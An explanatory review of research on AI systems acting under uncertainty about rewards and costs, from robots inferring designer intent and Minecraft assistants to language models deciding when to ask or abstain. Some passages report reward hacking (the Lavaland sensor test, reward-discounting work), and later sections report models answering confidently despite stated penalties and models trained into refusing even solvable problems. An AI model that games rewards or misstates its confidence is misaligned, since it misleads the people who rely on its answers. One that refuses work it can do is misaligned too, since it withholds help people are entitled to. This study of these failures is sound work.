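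Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, and usually assumes that the person is doing the task as well as they can. But people who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to act differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. When collecting the most reward, the demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

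### Treating the written reward function as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of having a robot infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence about what the designer intended. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into lava.

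The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w is the intended reward function and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the average reward, measured by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over intended reward functions. Alice's training environment contains no lava, so her written function would be equally likely whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. What she wrote therefore tells the robot about dirt and grass but nothing about lava.

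Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot careful. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves time worth 1, and the robot thinks crossing lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10 to the reward. The shortcut is worth 1 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample reward functions from its distribution and choose the route with the best worst case. The shortcut could be worth −9, so this robot goes around.

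Such a robot also avoids unknown terrain that would be good to cross, such as a pot of gold. If it could ask Alice first, it would take the shortcut only when it was worthwhile, for an average of (0 + 1 + 11) / 3 = 4, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The paper predicts that such follow-up questions will be key, but its experiments do not include them.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the route with the best worst case can depend on which outcome counts as zero. If the robot measures outcomes relative to its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. In preliminary tests, comparing routes with typical behaviour in the training environment worked best, possibly because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

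### The Lavaland test

The experiments used a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could tell which terrain each cell contained. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward function literally.

Another version tested reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors indicated the same terrain for every cell during training, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot sometimes headed for the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design preferred the target that both sensors identified, because Alice's function could have relied on either sensor and produced the same behaviour in training.

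A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 numbers per cell. The researchers fitted the written reward function to 1,000 terrain samples that included no lava, with rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Inverse reward design again reduced the share of runs that entered lava. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains. If the classifier labels lava as "target", uncertainty about the reward weights does little to correct the error, because it happens before the robot uses the reward.

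The designer was simulated, with no human participants, and its errors were random. A real designer might make the same mistake repeatedly, which this model doesn't cover. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function, the same requirement that limits a classifier with a distribution over costs.

### AssistanceZero

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person has a blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant has over 20,000 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. Correctly placing or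 removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With various modifications, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the goal and then plans with its predictions. A neural network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs:

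- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- an estimate of future reward
- a suggestion for what the assistant should do

A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, tries sequences of actions. It averages the reward over the possible houses from the first output and samples the person's responses from the second. In the same test as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

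Laidlaw and colleagues then compared it with assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict people's actions from 10,000 simulated building sessions and acted when it was confident, much like software that autocompletes code. Another was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant (supervised fine-tuning). The table gives the results with a more realistic simulated person.

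| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant learned by imitating recordings of only nine sessions, while AssistanceZero practised repeatedly with a simulated person and received rewards based on the true blueprint. Some of the gap may come from practice rather than planning under uncertainty. PPO is a closer comparison because it had the same kind of practice. The study also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours outputs like those they rated highly. Raters would have struggled to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

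In a user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

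The assistant knew from the start that every wrong block lost 1 point, but it had to work out which house the person wanted. Its uncertainty was therefore more like uncertainty about a label than uncertainty about costs. To cover both, θ would also have to describe, for example, how much more the person minds a misplaced wall than a wall of the wrong colour.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

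AssistanceZero learns from actions, but most people tell a language-model assistant what they want in words, and their requests are often ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR for deciding when to ask a clarifying question. It needs no extra training. For each request, it works as follows:

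1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes several things the user might mean.
2. It scores how well each interpretation fits the conversation, and the program converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be.
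4. The program asks the best question if the expected result, minus the costs of the question and the answer, is better than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose someone asks an assistant who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. They could mean the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, or the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. Say a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking which film they mean subtracts 0.1 in total. If the assistant gives the 1947 film a probability of 60% and the remake 40%, answering "Gwenn" is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, it should answer immediately, because 0.95 is more than 0.9.

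The decision also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. If the user can correct the assistant, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, answering "Gwenn" at 60% has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Answering first is then better than asking, because the user has to step in only 40% of the time. Acting first would be wrong for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting files.

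In the question-answering tests, each message's cost depended on its word limit. A message within its limit had zero cost, and beyond that the cost rose steadily to 1 at twice the limit. The user therefore stated the cost of being asked, and REVOIR estimated only the benefit. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only when combined with a second one.

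### Less uncertainty is not the same as a better decision

Many earlier methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, and keep asking questions until the uncertainty is low enough. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. But an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting anything the user cares about.

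Suppose an assistant is making breakfast. The user is equally likely to want the blue cup or the red one, and the right cup is worth 0.1. There is also a 10% chance that the user has a nut allergy. Adding nuts is worth 1 if there is no allergy and −100 if there is.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
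| Which cup? | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Any nut allergy? | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Asking about the cup removes about twice as much uncertainty as asking about the allergy, but the answer about the allergy is worth 18 times as much. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so the entropy would be the same if the nuts were harmless.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that choosing questions by entropy is a special case of their method, in which the reward is the log probability that the assistant gives to the user's true intent (the negative of cross-entropy). Minimising entropy is therefore best for a user who cares only about how accurately the assistant guesses their intent, but most users also care about what it does next.

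To measure the difference, the researchers built a version of REVOIR that seeks information instead of better answers. They tested both versions on ambiguous questions from the CondAmbigQA dataset. Another language model played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. With a small Llama model, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information-seeking version's best score was 0.540, with 5.3 questions. As its word limits increased, it asked up to 9 questions without improving its score.

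These differences are small, partly because there was little room for improvement. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered directly, and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. REVOIR had a clearer advantage in the number of questions. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9 at the most generous word limits. For the information-seeking version, the total rose from 9.1 to 10.2.

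### Household preferences

REVOIR's largest gains came on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. All methods in the table used a version of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The first figure in each pair is for users whose profiles were available as examples or training data, and the second is for new users.

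| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5%, 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompting | 34.7%, 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1%, 42.9% | 9.8, 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1%, 50.8% | 22.2, 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no example users | 51.5%, 49.5% | 2.0, 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 58.8%, 56.0% | 2.1, 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5%, 65.5% | 0 |

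REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked roughly a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking. The other methods could ask at any time.

The way REVOIR represents its uncertainty explains much of this result. The version in the table gives each possible preference its own probability. Another version kept six guesses at the user's complete set of preferences. Without example users, that version satisfied only 33% to 36%, no better than ordinary prompting, although it used the same rule for deciding whether to ask. Six guesses can't cover many combinations, so the true one is probably missing, and the rule is of little use when it is.

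### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether extra reasoning makes a language model ask better questions without a method like REVOIR. They used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. When they raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked few questions. The models tested were all small, so stronger ones might behave differently.

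Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dealt with ambiguity in another way, by answering several interpretations at once. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. Its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, but the scoring didn't penalise length, so covering every interpretation didn't lower the score. This approach is sensible when the user can easily pick out the relevant part, but not when the assistant has to choose a single action, such as which flight to book.

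### Asking the user or checking the facts

An assistant may also be unsure what to do because it lacks facts that the user shouldn't have to supply. If a customer asks an airline's assistant for a "later" flight, only the customer can say whether that means later that day or later that week. But the assistant should look up the ticket number and the available seats itself.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, analysed 19,022 steps from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They found that 89.1% of the missing information was about the world, such as bookings and company rules, and 10.9% was about what the user wanted. Their method, PROUR, proposes several interpretations of the request and estimates which action the assistant would take under each. If different interpretations lead to different actions, the assistant asks the user. If the best action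 is unclear even within a single interpretation, the assistant checks the facts with its software tools.

For example, if "later that day" would clearly lead to one booking and "later that week" to another, the assistant should ask the customer which they meant. If it doesn't know under either interpretation whether the ticket can be changed, it should check the rules first, because asking the customer which day they prefer won't settle that.

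PROUR completed 28.17% of tasks, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and used about two fewer steps per task. The users were simulated, and the main tests used a fairly small language model. PROUR decides by comparing its uncertainty with fixed thresholds, so unlike REVOIR's, its decisions don't depend on how much a mistake would matter. It could ask the user about two nearly identical seats as easily as about two non-refundable flights.

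### Questions about what the teacher overlooked

Robots often learn a reward function from demonstrations, but the people giving them can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot might then wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter.

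*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a diagnosis of which aspects of the task the teacher neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught aspects, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which movement in each pair they prefer, picking the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty the most. This is the entropy approach again, but the robot is now uncertain mainly about aspects that matter, so it is less likely to waste questions. It can also tell the person which aspect to focus on.

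In simulations with a robot arm, this method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. The score measures how good the robot's preferred movements are according to the true reward function.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of the four combinations of having or not having the corrected starting belief and the explanation of what to focus on. Both features significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But some participants felt constrained by having to focus on one aspect, and the group showed no significant preference for having explanations.

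The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, so the study tested whether a robot can recover an assigned goal from human answers. People with their own, less definite preferences might answer less consistently. The robot also received a perfect diagnosis of which aspects the demonstrations had neglected. In the simulations, it had to make this diagnosis itself and sometimes classed a well-taught aspect as neglected. It then discarded correct information and needed several questions to recover it.

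Focusing on one aspect for too long also hurt performance in simulation. With only one neglected aspect, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The agent could learn from the answers that the person wanted the cup kept away from people, but not how much that mattered compared with keeping it upright.

### Discounting uncertain rewards during training

Uncertainty about rewards can also limit reward hacking during training. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several estimates of an action's value disagree or when human annotators would rate the action differently. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and simulated robots. The evidence is thin, because the three "annotators" were programs and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where there is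 most disagreement. If every annotator overlooks the same flaw, their ratings agree and the agent can exploit the flaw for full reward.

### When the user model is wrong

In the 2016 navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfect the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching the human, and one that expected perfection couldn't tell apart the many reward functions that make the same path optimal.

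Laidlaw and colleagues compared simulated builders with real people to find a good user model for Minecraft. The imitation models learned from 18 sessions with five people. In the last column, lower numbers mean better predictions of what people did when they built alone.

| Builder | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 80% | – |
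| Trained only to maximise reward (PPO) | 96% | 99% | 12.23 |
| Trained only to imitate people | 17% | 41% | 1.89 |
| Imitation combined with planning | 44% | 75% | 1.98 |

The builder that maximised reward was far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The pure imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Builders that combined imitation with planning worked at a realistic speed and were nearly as accurate, and the assistants trained with them generally worked best with other simulated builders too. The assistant in the human study was trained with one of these combined models, so the model was good enough to train an assistant that helped real people, at least with this task.

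REVOIR has not had a comparable test with real users, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read recorded conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter, and rejected 10 answers that people would have accepted. Real users may therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated user did in the tests.

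In another test, users gave unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly", 20% of the time. REVOIR's internal user model did not account for such replies, but REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer. In further tests with the smallest model, REVOIR's accuracy held up even when most replies were unhelpful, while the ReAct assistants' accuracy fell.

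An unhelpful reply gives the assistant little reason to change its weights, but a wrong one can mislead it. Suppose the person asking about Santa means the 1947 film but mistakenly says they saw the 1994 remake. If the user model gives such mistakes almost no probability, the weight on the remake rises to almost 100%. A second question then appears to have no value, so the assistant confidently gives the wrong answer.

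## Language models told the cost of an error

Asking people about costs helps only if the system acts on what they say. Researchers have tested whether language models use such information by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so the models only have to decide when an answer is worth the risk. In most of these tests, raising the penalty barely changed how often the models answered.

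### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability c, its expected score is c − (1 − c) · λ. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is 0 or more, which means when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule in different units.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of an answer that is 95% likely to be right |
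|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −4.05 |

A model can break this rule because its estimate of c is wrong. It can also break the rule with a good estimate if it ignores the stated cost, like the pneumonia software that reported the more probable class.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

One explanation for this failure is that developers rarely score models this way. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which makes λ zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this encourages confident falsehoods, because developers choose data, training methods and models by their benchmark scores. They first made the argument in a preprint, *Why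 Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy places it below o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading this made fewer errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics the double-checking version scored higher for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the second answer served to pick the better of the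 two.)

All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the double check were negative, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Penalties of up to 100

In other tests, models responded much less to the stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RiskEval, which states the penalty for a wrong answer and asks the model for its confidence. The paper tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). As the penalty rose to 100, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence stayed the same.

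The models often answered when their stated confidence was low enough that they should have abstained. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 67.5%. At penalties of 10 or more, answering required a confidence of at least 90.9%, and the model's decisions matched this rule in only 0.5% of cases.

The wording of RiskEval's prompt may have contributed to the results, because it offered the option to abstain but also told the model to "provide your best answer". A second version kept that instruction and added that a model without enough confidence should abstain to avoid the penalty, but the results hardly changed.

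*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with no stated penalty for a wrong answer and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any of the five conditions, although "I don't know" was a listed option. The models got between 6% and 36% of these questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 6% of the time loses a net average of about 5 points per question.

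There were exceptions on GPQA, where the models were right only 24% to 74% of the time. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models responded to the penalty, but these increases are far too small when answering requires 99% confidence.

In some cases a model's reasoning reached the right decision, but its answer didn't follow it. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a salary problem was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty and called "I don't know" the safest reply. It then gave a wrong number.

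Kalai and colleagues may have seen a clearer response because their prompts were different. They told the models the probability below which to abstain, while the other two groups stated only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues also used stronger models and different questions. Even those models date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

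### Applying the rule outside the model

If a model reports its confidence but doesn't act on it, a short program can apply the rule instead. Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below λ / (1 + λ). The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that different penalties can be averaged, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

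| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 93.5% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule helped all ten models, but none reached 0. Their stated confidence on these questions was much too high, and GPT-4.1-mini's was off by an average of 84 percentage points. A program can make sure the penalty is used, but it can't correct the models' probabilities. GPT-5-nano scored near zero mostly because the program withheld nearly all of its answers.

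On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the best score with the rule was 0.007, so again the gain came almost entirely from avoiding losses. The school mathematics problems left little room for improvement, and the rule made GPT-5-nano's results slightly worse. The model's answers were nearly always right, but its average confidence in them was only 81%, so the program withheld many correct ones.

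### Offering a way out and raising the stakes

A model that abstains often may be responding only to the suggestion that it can, not to the stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in a November 2026 test of 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the threshold, as in Kalai and colleagues' test, and some added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

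With a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more often. Some models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one, which no fixed belief about the answer can justify.

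Moon then removed the need to estimate anything by giving the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct, and the threshold for answering. If the probability is 70%, for instance, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models scored 0.037 on average, so they failed to combine the probability and the threshold even when given both.

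Larger models do better at this, though not reliably. In earlier studies that Moon reviews, frontier models refused more often as the stated penalty grew, and they made better choices when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Large models can also abstain too often. GPT-4o was told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%, but it abstained on 47% of questions.

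### Training with the penalty in the reward

Mohamadi and colleagues address this problem by including the penalty for wrong answers in training. Language models that solve mathematics problems often learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps the reward of 1 for a correct answer but gives 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer.

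The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, for each of five penalties. They tested the copies on 2,538 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The last two columns, calculated from the other figures, show how each copy would score at a low and a high penalty.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
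|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one percentage point of correct answers. Further reductions in errors lost more correct answers per error avoided. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost about eight correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is 10 but not if it is 5. The researchers picked each copy's best training step by its score on the same problems, so the results may slightly overstate performance.

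Training with the penalty also did better than applying the rule to stated confidence, at least at high penalties. The comparison model had been trained to report calibrated confidence, and a program withheld its answers when that confidence was below the threshold. At a penalty of 10, both systems were wrong on just under 3% of problems, but the comparison model solved 42.7%, against 62.9% for the copy trained with that penalty. With no penalty, the two were nearly equal.

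The copies can also work in sequence. The most cautious one tries each problem first, and if it abstains, the next most cautious takes over. With all five copies, the sequence answered 90.0% of problems correctly and 10.0% wrongly, averaging 1.6 attempts per problem. Without the copy trained with no penalty, it answered 88.5% correctly and 6.9% wrongly, and abstained on 4.6%.

### One model for every penalty

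Keeping a copy for each penalty is awkward, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all five. Each training problem came with a randomly chosen penalty, stated in the prompt and used in the reward. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies.

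The averaging result helps explain this. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected reward is the same as if every problem had the mean penalty, here 3.6. Learning one policy for that mean is easier than learning how behaviour should vary with the penalty, and it earns much of the available reward. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on all five penalties.

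This matters for any system that learns costs after training. Suppose a company trains a model with a penalty of 1, then asks its customers and finds that a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good. In the table, when wrong answers are scored with a penalty of 10, the copy trained with a penalty of 1 scores 0.25 and the copy trained with a penalty of 10 scores 0.35. Telling the model the new penalty would recover little of that difference if the model hardly responds to it.

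The company could retrain the model or keep several copies ready, but the copies cover only penalties chosen in advance, and each copy treats every error as equally bad. A threshold outside the model works better here if the probabilities are good, because it can use a new cost immediately, even one that differs from question to question.

Moon had similar trouble training a model to follow stated thresholds. A version of OLMo 3 trained on two thresholds did not follow new ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training on four thresholds made it answer less as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on.

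### When training ends in silence

A penalty in the reward can also teach a model to abstain on everything, as a penalty of 20 did in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10% as it learned which ones it could solve.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an abrupt change in how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters abstained as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. The model began with about 70% accuracy, so answering every question would break even at a penalty of 2.34. After training at a quarter of this penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. After training at four times this penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had originally solved eight times out of eight. It should have kept answering those problems,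 so it had learned a single decision for all problems instead of deciding on each one separately.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes how a model gets stuck in this state. If the model starts out answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers its probability of answering. Once that probability is close to zero, further changes to the model have almost no effect on how often it answers, so the training signal fades, as does the usual term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The model can still escape, but this can take an extremely long time.

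One way to keep a model from abstaining too often is to penalize needless abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and rewards it for declining the unanswerable ones and explaining what is missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious. A penalty of 1 restored more of its accuracy than a penalty of 0.5, and the model was still good at declining unanswerable questions. The penalty is a second cost that developers have to specify.

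### Training a separate selector

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares training the model that answers with training a second component that decides whether to show the answer. The study used Qwen3-14B and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The tests required 65% or 85% confidence, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 for a wrong answer. Neither threshold had appeared in the reinforcement training.

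For the second approach, the original model wrote 8,000 candidate answers, and a separately trained copy learned to predict which were correct. The researchers calibrated its predictions on another 500 questions. As a simpler baseline, they asked the original model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the result in the same way. The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

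| Method | Coverage | Share of given answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-trained version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Baseline filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 |

The selector gave more answers than the baseline, and fewer of them were wrong. Its coverage fell from about 41% at the lower threshold to 21% at the higher one. Coverage fell by only 2 percentage points for both the best reinforcement-trained version and a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

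One possible reason is the scoring rule. At a threshold of 65%, a correct answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one scores −0.65. At 85%, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The gap is 1 in both cases, and this kind of training uses only the differences in score between responses to the same question. If none of those responses is an abstention, the training signal is the same at both thresholds, and the model can't learn anything about the cost of an error.

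The results don't rule out reinforcement learning for this purpose. The differences between the training variants were too uncertain to show which was best, and each run used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. The automatic grading was also strict. A reviewer who checked a sample of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong, although fixing those grades hardly changed the selector's advantage.

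The selector did not transfer well. On NQ-Open it beat the baseline on average but scored −0.012, worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, answering is better than abstaining only if fewer than 15% of the answers are wrong, and about 34% were. Moon found a similar problem with a threshold applied outside the model. After calibration on TriviaQA, this method was tested on another set of questions at a 75% threshold, and it did worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". Applying the rule outside the model therefore requires recalibrating the probabilities for each new kind of question.

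### Different costs for different questions

All of these tests give every wrong answer in a run the same penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead assigns each question its own penalty. Half of its 15,000 questions have answers, and the model should refuse the other half, which includes questions with missing information.

AI judges supplied the costs. From each group of four questions, they chose the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost for each question, with the median set to 2. The costs range from 0.07 to 105.

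A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses the question's cost, L. A proper refusal earns 1, and refusing a question that has an answer loses C_R, which the main tests set to 2. For a question that has an answer, answering is better when p − (1 − p) · L ≥ −C_R, where p is the probability of being right. This gives

p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

If C_R is 0, the threshold is the same as the earlier one, with L as the penalty. With C_R at 2, a medical question with a cost of 14.56 requires about 81% confidence, and the question with the highest cost requires about 97%. Half of the costs in the benchmark are 2 or less. At those costs the threshold is zero or negative, so a model that knows the question has an answer should always guess. A user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wild guess about trivia would need a lower C_R.

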